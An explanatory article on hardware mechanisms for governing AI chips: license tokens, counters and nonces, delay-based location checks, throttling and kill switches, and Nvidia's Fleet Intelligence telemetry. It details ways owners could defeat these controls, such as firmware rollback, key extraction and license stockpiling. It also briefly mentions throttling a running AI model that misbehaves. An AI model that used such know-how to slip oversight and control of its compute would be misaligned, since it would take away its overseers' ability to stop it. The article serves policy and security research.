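# Phone-home telemetry and offline license tokens in AI chip governance

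## What chip governance asks of a chip, and which way information flows

AI chips are processors built for the large volume of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China. Researchers, think tanks and some legislators have also proposed building controls into the chips, so that rules on where a chip may run, or how much work it may do, can be enforced after the sale. Most of the proposals are of two kinds. In the first, the chip or software running alongside it reports the chip's location or use to an authority, which may be a regulator, a chipmaker acting for one, or a group of states. In the second, the chip works only while it holds an unexpired signed license, and the authority controls the chip by issuing or withholding renewals.

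### Why chips, and where sales rules stop

The case for starting with hardware is that it can't be copied. Anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A few companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States, also dominate the supply. TSMC leads in fabrication, Nvidia leads in design, and ASML and some others make the chipmaking machines. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule covering only those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

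Export rules apply to these chips only when the seller transfers them to the buyer. The exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of blacklisted organizations, and ships the chips. After that, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither exporters nor officials can reliably find out who holds a chip. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company he had created for the purpose. After a reseller delivered the chips, he put them in a nearby data center where inspectors would see them, and later sent them to China. Creating a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take investigators years. Moving a legally sold chip to an unapproved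 place or user is called diversion.

Even a chip that is never diverted can do work that the exporting government would never have agreed to support, and rules about sales do not cover that use. CNAS argues that because officials cannot see end users, they restrict exports across the board and block many harmless customers. Use after the sale matters even more when governments permit sales they once blocked. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formalized a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Once such a chip has legally arrived, any limit on its use depends either on promises and inspections or on the chip itself.

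### Controls in hardware or firmware

The usual umbrella term is "hardware-enabled mechanism". O'Gara and colleagues use it for solutions that advance an AI policy goal through functions built into the hardware used to develop and run AI systems. They include network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and they do not assume that new silicon is needed, because a firmware change may be enough. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions, and a manufacturer can update it without changing the circuits.

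Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that firmware-based licensing could reach new and already sold chips within about a year, while a more robust hardware version would take two to four years. The firmware version, however, remains vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

Commercial products already contain many of the mechanisms that chip governance would need. Apple's iPhones use them to block unauthorized applications, and Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But CNAS cautions that commercial versions are typically not built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and in chip governance the attacker may well be the chip's owner.

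*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that location verification and licensing do not exist on current AI chips, and that nobody can retrofit them unless certain firmware is already in place. Petrie was more hopeful, since public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had the security features his update would need. The two views are compatible because a chip may have suitable security features and still lack the mechanism. Chips with neither will stay in service for years.

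### Up, down, both or neither

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For a designer, or a company deciding whether to accept such a mechanism, the direction in which information flows matters at least as much, because it determines what the authority learns and what it can do in response.

Suppose a company legally buys 10,000 AI chips for a data center, on condition that they stay in the country and under the company's control. Then one night, 500 of them leave on a truck.

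In a *reporting design*, also known as phone-home telemetry, the site sends data to the authority. A chip might answer periodic signals from a server in a known location. The answer cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, could require such location check-ins, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Reports can also cover use, for example with a signed count of the operations a chip has performed. Once the 500 chips are moved, they either answer from too far away or stop answering. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that if many chips stopped answering, that alone would alert the authorities. Reporting does not restrict the chips, which compute at full speed in their new location while the authority sends inspectors, starts a prosecution or blocks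 the company's next order.

In a *license-only design*, information flows from the authority to the chips. Each of the 10,000 chips holds a license token, a small signed file that lets that one chip do a stated amount of work or run for a stated time. (This is different from an export license, which is the legal permit for a sale.) The chip deducts its use from this allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, it halts or runs at reduced capacity until a new token arrives. The authority can restrict a chip by withholding its next token, but it receives no account of what the chips are computing.

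A license can expire without any message reaching the chip, which makes it more dependable than an "off" command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably deliver such a command to a chip that is in an unknown location, physically shielded and offline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block any stop signal. The stop does come late, because a chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance, and CNAS notes that licensing does not imply a remote shutdown at will.

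If thieves took the 500 chips, the company reports the loss, the authority stops issuing tokens for them, and they stop working once their remaining allowance runs out. If the company secretly sold them, it can keep requesting tokens for all 10,000 chips and forward the 500 tokens to the buyer. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips could run on false license applications, and he relies on random inspections to detect missing chips. Licensing alone therefore works much better against theft than against a dishonest owner.

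A *hybrid design* partly closes that gap by sending information in both directions: the authority issues a new license only if it has received certain reports or proofs. CNAS suggests pairing licenses with a check such as location verification, so that exporters could sell to countries with a high risk of illegal re-export. In the example, the 500 chips fail their location check and get no tokens, whatever the company writes on its application. Petrie proposes that a chip instead supply signed evidence that it has used up its earlier licenses. This would hinder stockpiling, in which an owner saves unused licenses to keep chips running after the authority stops issuing them. The owner of a hybrid system has to disclose data and also depends on someone else's permission to keep its chips running.

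In the remaining case, information flows in neither direction, because the manufacturer fixes the rules at the point of sale. The best-known proposal is the "fixed set", which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a pod of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. If the 10,000 chips came as 40 pods of 250, each pod could do useful work, but the company would struggle to join all 40 for one very large training run. The chips send no reports and need no license renewals, so the 500 chips on the truck, which make up two whole pods, would work just as well at their destination, under the same limit on pod size. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could erode the limit, and that operators need some way to replace broken chips.

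The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlines a more ambitious kind of on-device rule, in which a compliance processor checks what the chip may compute and decision-makers can change the rules without retooling the hardware. This no longer fits the "neither" case, because rule changes made after the sale have to be sent to the chip. The owner then has to ask who may send them.

### The security terms these designs share

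A *digital signature* lets a recipient check who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check that signature but cannot produce a new one.

Licenses and reports use signatures in opposite directions. The authority signs a license and the chip checks it, so the chip needs to store only the public key. Petrie counts this as a strength because the chip then contains no secret to steal. His design wires the public key permanently into the circuit, which keeps an attacker from replacing it. The chip signs a report and the authority checks it, so the chip must hold a private key. An owner who extracted that key could load it onto another chip elsewhere, as O'Gara and colleagues note, and that chip would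 then answer location checks in place of the original.

An *attestation* is a statement about a chip's identity or state, such as which firmware version it is running, signed with a key held inside the chip. The signature proves which chip made the statement, but not that the underlying measurement was accurate. If someone has tampered with the meter, the chip will put a valid signature on a false number.

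A *device ID* is an identifier that is unique to one chip and hard to change. Each license includes the device ID of the chip it is for, because otherwise a single license could unlock thousands of chips.

An owner could still give the same chip the same valid license over and over. There are two common defenses against this. A *protected counter* is on-chip memory that can only count upward. The chip uses it to record the number of the latest license it has accepted, and rejects any license without a higher number. The counter can be made from a row of microscopic fuses that the chip burns one after another. A *nonce* is a number used only once. The chip generates a new one, often at random, and accepts only a license made for that nonce, so an earlier license no longer works.

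If the chip has a protected counter, the authority can issue a batch of numbered licenses in advance, and the chip can use them one by one without sending anything out. A nonce requires a new number to go from the chip to the authority before every license.

This matters most in an *air-gapped facility*, a site whose computers have no network connection to the outside. Many leading AI developers are considering air gaps, among other measures, to protect their systems. A location signal sent over the internet cannot reach a chip behind an air gap, but somebody can carry in a license on a storage device.

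### The proposals of January 2024, and what "offline" means

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for hardware-based technical solutions that might exempt chips from export controls. Two reports then put licensing on the policy agenda within ten days of each other. In one of them, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published on January 8, 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses". A security module on the chip would tie its operation to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. They also discussed "verification", in which a chip's user makes checkable claims about how the chip is used. The proposals therefore included, from the start, both information flowing up from the user and permission flowing down to the chip. They thought that leading firms could add adequate security with between 18 months and four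 years of technical effort.

On January 18 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they introduced two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. Petrie credits both January reports with the idea of offline licensing, and later writers have mostly kept RAND's name for it.

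"Offline" means that the chip needs no live connection while it works, but information can still leave the site. In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner of air-gapped chips collects their device IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and the application may also require the owner's identity, the purpose of use and the location. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), licensed chips periodically "check in" for extensions, either digitally or through people. Petrie's 2025 design requires more communication, because thousands of small circuits on each chip generate their own nonces. Their allowances also return to zero whenever the chip loses power, so every restart requires another exchange with the authority. Even in the version that sends the least information, the list of 10,000 device IDs that a courier takes out of the example data center reveals how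 many chips the company has.

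## Issuing and checking an offline license, step by step

### What a license contains and how a chip checks it

Petrie's 2024 firmware design uses the simplest offline license that anyone has described in detail. The license is a small file with three entries: the chip's ID, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the timing signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits.) The authority signs the file with its private key, or several authorities sign it together.

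Before the chip looks at any license it runs secure boot, a common security feature that checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to start if anyone has changed it. This protects the licensing code, which is itself part of the firmware. The chip then goes through four steps:

1. It searches its local memory for a license. Ideally the owner can store several there, so that work doesn't stop each time one runs out.
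2. It tests the license. The device ID must match the chip's own, the license number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be a sensible figure (a negative one fails), and the signature must fit the authority's public key. If no stored license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute.
3. It records the license number in memory that the owner cannot reset, and then adds the licensed cycles to its allowance.
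4. It works normally, subtracting cycles from the allowance as it uses them. At zero it halts and goes back to step 1.

The order within step 3 matters because, if the chip waited to make the record until the license had run out, the owner could cut the power just before then and reuse the license. The comparison in step 2 also has to be strict. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one it used. Read literally, that rule would accept an equal number, so an owner could reload the latest license forever.

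Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.8 GHz uses 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts about 556,000 seconds, or 6.4 days. The company with 10,000 chips would need about 570,000 such licenses a year to run them around the clock. Petrie expects that owners could automate most of the work.

An owner could bypass the license check by installing old firmware, which carries a valid manufacturer's signature but contains no licensing code. The defense is rollback protection, a record of the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, which can be raised but not lowered. For chips already sold, someone has to get the owner to install the new version and raise that minimum, and Petrie would have the chip attest that this has happened. A bug in a later release could also leave some chips permanently vulnerable, because a chip whose owner never updates it will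 keep accepting the faulty version.

### Counters, nonces and what has to leave the site

The test on license numbers works only if the chip's record survives a power cut and the owner cannot restore an earlier version. Ordinary flash memory keeps the record through a power cut, but an owner can copy its contents before using a license and write them back afterwards. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

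Petrie therefore suggests using the same kind of one-way fuses that hold the minimum firmware version, but these are scarce. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, and Nvidia's public documents do not make clear how many the H100 has. If a chip has 100 spare bits, burns one for each license, and stays in service for five years, the average license has to last at least 18 days. Licenses of 6.4 days would use up all 100 bits in 21 months, after which the chip could accept no more licenses.

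Restarts make the shortage worse. In this design, the chip loses the unused part of its license whenever it powers off, so it must start a new license and burn another bit at the next boot. An owner who restarts its chips every two weeks would need at least 130 licenses in five years, however large each one is.

To avoid that loss, the chip would have to save its remaining allowance in memory that it can rewrite but the owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues sketch how this might work for a running count. The chip keeps the count in fast memory and copies it to flash once an hour, since writing more often would be slow and would wear out the flash. A capacitor on the chip holds enough charge for one last copy when the power fails. They add that designers should expect owners to time power cuts deliberately.

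The advantage of a counter is one-way delivery. Once the authority has the list of device IDs, it can send licenses to the devices without needing anything back from them.

If the chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie's fallback is to use a nonce. At every boot and renewal, the chip generates a request containing random data (the nonce), and the owner forwards it to the authority. The authority signs the request and sends it back, which could happen immediately for chips it has already approved. The chip does no work until the signed request arrives. From these requests, the authority can learn something about when chips run and restart.

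The counter is the better choice if the owner objects to outgoing data and the chip has enough fuses. Chips already in service may not have enough, and nobody can add fuses to a finished chip.

### A lock in thousands of pieces

Firmware licensing relies on a single check, and anyone who gets past it unlocks the chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of what he calls security blocks, small circuits built in among the chip's ordinary ones. Each block controls a minor function the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. If even some of these functions fail, the overall computation comes out wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors.

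Every block keeps its own allowance. It starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block accepts a license, falls by one with each operation the block lets through, and stops the block's function when it gets back to zero. To obtain a license, the block generates a random 128-bit nonce, other circuits on the chip collect the nonces and send them out, and the authority returns one license for each. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier license at about 1 in 10^25. (His inputs of a million chips, a thousand blocks each and two licenses a day for five years actually give a chance ten times smaller.)

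The requests are small, though bigger than a list of IDs. Petrie estimates 10 kilobytes of nonces. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes per renewal, and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. He acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may worry about what other data could leave with the nonces.

The main version has another weakness. The block stores only a public key, so it cannot sign its nonce, and the authority must rely on the owner to say which chip produced it. An owner with approval for 10,000 chips could submit nonces from other chips that the authority doesn't know about, as long as the total looked right. To prevent this, another part of the chip would have to sign the nonce with a private key.

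Petrie proposes building several kinds of block into each chip, so that no single flaw defeats all of them. One kind replaces the random nonce with the block's ID joined to a count of the licenses it has accepted. The block keeps this count by burning one bit of permanent memory per license. Daily licenses for five years need about 2,000 bits per block, which is feasible in new silicon designed for the purpose. Petrie offers this version because random number generators are hard to verify. It also restores one-way delivery, since an authority that has the block IDs can calculate each future nonce. However, writing the bits requires a high-voltage supply, which an owner might be able to disable.

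Other variants rely on a secret that the block shares with the authority. In one, both hold the same 256-bit key, a precaution in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. In another, which uses no cryptography, the manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into each block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 positions, and the license must contain the bits at those positions. After about 100 licenses, the owner has seen at most half of the bits and would have to guess around 25 to forge a license. Petrie estimates that this would take roughly a year with a one-second delay per attempt. That estimate holds only if the owner cannot keep drawing new nonces until one specifies mostly bits the owner has already seen.

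The versions differ most when a chip loses power:

| Version | What the chip must store | What leaves the site | After a power-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware with counter (2024) | Number of the last license, in fuses | Device IDs, once | Starts the next saved license and burns a fuse |
| Firmware with request (2024) | No record of past licenses | One request per boot and per renewal | Waits for a reply |
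| Blocks with random nonces (2025) | Public key | One nonce per block per license | Waits for a reply to every block |
| Blocks with counters (2025) | About 2,000 bits per block | Block IDs, once | Starts the next saved licenses and burns a bit in every block |
| Blocks with 10,000 shared bits (2025) | The shared bits | One nonce per block per license | Waits for a reply, which reveals up to 50 more bits per block |

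### What the license should count

The authority must also choose a unit for measuring how much use a license allows. Petrie chose clock cycles in 2024 because they are the closest unit to hours of use, every AI chip can count them, and he aimed only to switch chips on or off. A chip probably has several clocks and could compare them to detect tampering with one. If the readings disagree, Petrie proposes that the chip discard the rest of the license. But clock cycles are a poor measure of work done. A chip that is switched on but idle uses up its license about as fast as a busy one, and an owner who slows a chip to 1.2 GHz would extend the 6.4-day license to 9.6 days.

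Counting operations ties the license more closely to the work the chip does. If a chip can do 10^15 operations per second, a license for 10^21 operations lasts 11.6 days at full speed and 23 days at half load, and an idle chip uses none of it. The authority can also choose which operations to count. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, following the 2024 RAND report. For example, the volume of data moving between chips suggests that a model is being trained or run across many of them, and use of the floating-point units suggests high-accuracy matrix multiplication.

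AI chips already have performance counters for most of these quantities, but engineers built them for debugging, and the user can reset them. Ansari therefore judges that adapting these counters is the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a hostile owner.

Calendar time is the only unit that gives a license an expiry date. The other two limit how much a chip does but let the owner decide when. A date requires a clock that keeps correct time while the chip is off, which in practice means a battery, and the owner has an incentive to slow that clock down. O'Gara and colleagues say this could be done by changing the clock's surroundings or power supply. They suggest calibrating the clock continuously for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's keys if the sensor readings are abnormal. An expiry date also disadvantages honest owners, because their licenses keep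 running down while their chips are idle.

Operations are the natural unit for a license that enforces a limit on how much training someone may do. If the authority mainly wants to be able to stop a chip soon, it needs licenses that expire on a set date or permit only a small number of operations.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a valid license could drop to a lower speed or lose a single capability, such as fast memory transfers, instead of shutting down. A late courier would then reduce the chip's performance, whereas a full shutdown would stop everything it was running. In RAND's version of offline licensing, according to Ansari, a chip whose license has expired falls back to 1% of its computing performance.

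Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out how a chip could slow itself selectively. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running large language models and restricted parts of its memory system to as little as an eighth of normal. The controls they selected caused slowdowns of up to about 80%, depending on what the model was doing. Shrinking the cache, the fast on-chip memory that the cores share, slowed the processing of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of the answer. A license that restricts only the cache's size or only its response time would therefore leave one of these two stages running at nearly full speed.

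Even an 80% cut in speed may be too weak for enforcement. Ten thousand chips running at a fifth of their speed still provide as much computing power as 2,000 at full speed, and they can do so indefinitely without another license. At RAND's 1%, they provide as much as 100. Ma and Forzani, however, wanted to restrain an AI model that misbehaves while it is running, and for that purpose a partial and quickly reversible slowdown is an advantage.

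### How long a chip keeps running

Once the authority stops issuing licenses, a chip can run for at most

T = (A + S) ÷ r

where A is the allowance left on the chip, S is the total allowance in the licenses its owner has saved, and r is the rate at which the chip uses allowance up. Suppose a chip is halfway through a license of 10^15 cycles and the owner has four more in storage. The chip has 4.5 × 10^15 cycles left, which at 1.8 GHz is 29 days.

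That figure assumes the chip runs without a break. A license counted in cycles or operations doesn't expire with time, so an owner who runs the chip less can make the license last as long as they like. The authority can rely only on a limit on the remaining work, A + S. The company with 10,000 chips could run them all for 29 days, or run 1,000 at a time for more than eight months. Setting a deadline requires an expiry date checked against a trustworthy clock.

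The number of fuses limits how small T can be. If a shortage of spare bits forces the authority to issue 18-day licenses, and each chip keeps one in reserve to avoid interruptions, the authority may have to wait more than five weeks for the last chip to stop. Purpose-built blocks with 2,000 bits each would allow daily licenses and cut the wait to two days. Petrie says the authority can choose to issue more licenses at a time for the owner's convenience, or fewer to keep the power to halt chips in an emergency.

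Stockpiles can also build up without bad intent. If the authority issues a chip enough licenses to run all year and the owner switches it off for a fifth of that time, 73 days' worth will be left at the end of the year, ignoring the part-used licenses lost at each shutdown. The authority cannot tell, because it knows how many licenses it has issued but not how many the chip has used. To be safe, it has to assume the stockpile is as large as it could be.

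With random nonces, the owner cannot stockpile licenses, because each license works only with the nonce that a block has already generated. The owner could instead load several licenses in a row to build up A, but it would have to request each one from the authority, and a power cut would erase A.

For chips with counters, Petrie's remedy is a signed statement of how many licenses have been used. The authority subtracts that number from the number it has issued to get S, the stockpile of unused licenses. The owner gains nothing by sending an old statement. The count of used licenses only goes up, so an old statement would make the stockpile look larger. If the chip can load licenses before they are needed, the statement should also include the remaining allowance. Otherwise the owner could load every license at once and report them all as used.

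This works, but the design no longer relies on licenses alone. The chip now needs a private key to sign with, a secret that Petrie's public-key licenses did not require. With every renewal, the authority also receives a signed report of how much each chip has run. An authority that refuses to collect usage reports has to find a dependable clock or accept a larger S.

### What exists so far

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought this was probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put on some of its graphics cards in 2021, because licensing does not require distinguishing one kind of work from another. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public implementation of either the firmware or the security blocks for any AI chip. The security blocks would take years to reach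 products even if a designer began now.

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He gave cryptographic licensing the same grade where it must withstand a hostile state, and a better one where it builds on security features that chips already have. Ma and Forzani wrote in July that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, but they relied on similar surveys, so their paper adds little independent evidence. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the operating license as a CNAS proposal.

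Some commercial chips already check licenses in ordinary use, as in Intel's scheme, which O'Gara and colleagues identify as Intel On Demand. A customer who defeated that scheme would get only some free features, so its use doesn't show how well a license would resist a government that wants thousands of AI chips. Petrie hopes only that physical attacks on his own firmware version would be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

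Several research prototypes implement parts of the mechanism. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the company Mithril Security, in which the owner of an AI model leases it to an untrusted borrower. The model runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, which reports how much computing the borrower does and lets the owner switch the model off. The developers said the system might not be ready to deploy, partly because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It also controls only the model, so the borrower can still use the machine for anything else.

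*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), adds a switch to the circuit designs of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Forzani verified that the switch accepts an authenticated command, uses a counter to reject a repeated one, and turns computing off or on. Checking a command takes about 1,376 clock cycles. Because the switch depends on an "off" command and not an expiring license, an owner can defeat it by blocking the message.

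*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) comes closest to a working license check, though its purpose is to protect small accelerators from faulty or hostile software. El-Hadedy built a gate in front of an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. A separate board approves each job, which is one complete set of instructions to the accelerator, and seals it with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts only a number higher than the last, and marks that number as used before letting the job start. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of a job.

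Steps 2 and 3 of Petrie's procedure can therefore be built, at least at this small scale. But El-Hadedy's gate has no memory that survives a reset. Resetting the chip clears the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so he has to assume that untrusted software cannot trigger a reset, and he leaves out physical attacks. In chip governance, the untrusted party controls the site and can cut the power, which is why Petrie's designs need fuses or fresh nonces.

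## Collecting usage and location reports from chips

A missing chip stops working when its license runs out, but the authority that issued the license never learns where the chip went. To find out, the authority needs information from the chip's site. A report can include the chip's identity and location, how much work it has done, and what kind of work that was, or only whether the chip complied with a rule.

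### What a report can disclose

Identity is the simplest thing to report, and mobile phones already report theirs. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that each phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, and the network can turn away a phone whose number is on a list of stolen ones. A plain number would be too easy to copy, so an AI chip would sign its report with its private key.

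A location report adds a measurement of where the signed answer came from. The most promising method relies on the server's clock, and the chip signs only its identity.

A usage report gives a quantity, such as operations performed or energy consumed. The position of the meter matters as much as the signature. A chip can sign the total if the meter is inside it, but if ordinary software on the host computer reads and sends the total, the authority is relying on a machine the owner controls.

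Workload reports rely on similar meters but give more detail. An analyst could use the reports to guess whether the owner is training a model or running a finished one, so a commercial owner has the most reason to object to them.

A chip or a trusted server can also compare a measurement with a rule and report only whether the chip complies. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends metering that would detect violations without revealing sensitive data. The chip or server that makes the comparison still handles the full measurement, so the authority has to trust it.

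| Report | What signs it | How often the site could send it | Who can read the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip's private key | At enrollment, then on request | The authority |
| Location | The chip signs its identity; the server times the answer | At every challenge, for example daily | Whoever runs the server |
| Amount of use | The chip, if the meter is inside it | Anything from every few seconds to once per license | Whoever receives the totals |
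| Type of workload | The chip, if the meters are inside it | Often, because workloads change | Whoever receives the readings |
| Yes or no | The component that checked the rule | Once per reporting period | Only the component that checked the rule |

A signature proves who sent a report but doesn't hide its contents. To keep network operators and other outsiders from reading the report, the sender also has to encrypt it for the intended reader.

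### Measuring distance by signal delay

GPS is poorly suited to locating AI chips. The satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and they can be faked. IAPS cites researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since an owner can route traffic through a machine in another country.

With delay-based location, the chip doesn't report a position at all. The check goes like this:

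1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key it holds for that device ID.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

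Suppose the chip's answer reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The round trip was therefore at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but it can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 1,900 km away.

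The closer a server is to a restricted country, the shorter the round trip must be to show that a chip is not there. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a round trip between the chip and a server in Seoul must take less than 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 millisecond.

Most ordinary errors make a chip look farther away than it is. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km between points 7,500 km apart. Congestion and the time the chip takes to compute its signature add more delay. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance.

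Several servers in different directions can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km when servers are plentiful and well placed, but puts the error of delay-based methods in general at about 10 to 1,000 km.

An owner can delay a chip's response but can't send it before the nonce arrives. Delaying it therefore enlarges the area where the chip could be, and an unusually large area is a reason to investigate, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports mandatory tracking.

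This argument holds only if the server uses the right maximum signal speed. Radio and satellite signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with such a link could answer within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away. A private fiber line could also defeat a system that bases its limits on typical public internet delays.

The server could assume that signals travel at the full speed of light in a vacuum, which no owner can beat. But chips with honest owners would then fail more often, because their replies would arrive too late to prove that they were close enough. IAPS experimented with real ping times and thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Chips in one data center mostly share the same route to the server, so they would tend to pass or fail together. The practical remedy for a site that fails is a closer server or a better connection.

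Delay-based location checks offer no protection if an owner extracts a chip's private key and gives it to an accomplice near the server. IAPS expects these checks to deter most would-be smugglers but says technically advanced ones could still manipulate them.

### When a chip stops answering

A correct answer shows that a device holding the right key was within range at that moment. If no answer comes, the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, on a ship or in an air-gapped facility, or somebody may have smuggled it into China and connected it only to other smuggled chips.

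IAPS suggests that regulators treat a chip as suspicious and investigate if it stops reporting. It also suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual response time, though these can result from a new network route.

Suppose that on an ordinary day 100 of a company's 10,000 chips don't report because of repairs and maintenance. If 500 more stop reporting in one night, the authority has good reason to send an inspector. But if the company sold ten chips a week, it would lose 520 in a year without a sudden jump in missing reports, and could explain each loss as a hardware failure. The authority could ask to see the failed chips, but it would then be relying on physical inspection again.

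An authority can also make it a breach of the export conditions for an owner's chip to stop responding, so that officials can act without proving diversion. In a hybrid design, a chip that stops responding gets no further license. Both rules hurt honest owners with unreliable connections, who would need some way to report an outage or a failed chip.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest known reporting system for AI chips, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that would let data center operators monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Nvidia also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that the service became generally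 available in May 2026.

Nvidia's reporting agent is a program that the customer installs on the host computer. It only reads data and doesn't change the machine's settings. The agent normally streams its readings to a service on NGC, Nvidia's online platform. Nvidia hosts the data, and the customer sees it on a dashboard. The source code is public, so customers can check what the agent sends. An offline mode writes the readings to local files.

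Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, and the list includes most of the kinds of report described above:

- **Identity:** each GPU's serial number and unique identifier, an identifier for the host machine, its network addresses, and the serial numbers of its disks.
- **Amount of use:** how busy each GPU is, its clock speeds and power draw, how much memory is in use, and the energy it has consumed since the driver was last reloaded.
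- **Type of workload:** how much of the time the tensor cores (the circuits for AI arithmetic) are active, in which number formats, and how much data the GPU exchanges with others.

Nvidia gives a maintenance or performance reason for each item. For example, it wants readings on integer arithmetic because they help operators tune models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. They could also help an outsider infer that a site is running finished models rather than training new ones. The list contains no prompts, model weights or other customer files, but anyone with the readings from all 10,000 chips in the example could probably see when the company started a large job and how many chips it used.

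As it stands, the energy total would be a poor meter for enforcement because it resets to zero whenever somebody reloads the driver, and the agent runs on a computer that the customer controls.

Location is the weakest part of the published list, which has no field for a measured position or a signal delay. The closest items are the machine's public internet address, which an owner can disguise, and "compute zones", which are groups of machines. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells customers to assign these zones themselves, so a label such as "Malaysia" is only as reliable as the customer who chose it.

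The service can check a GPU's identity by cryptographically verifying its integrity through Nvidia's attestation service, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. The service's other features also support Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

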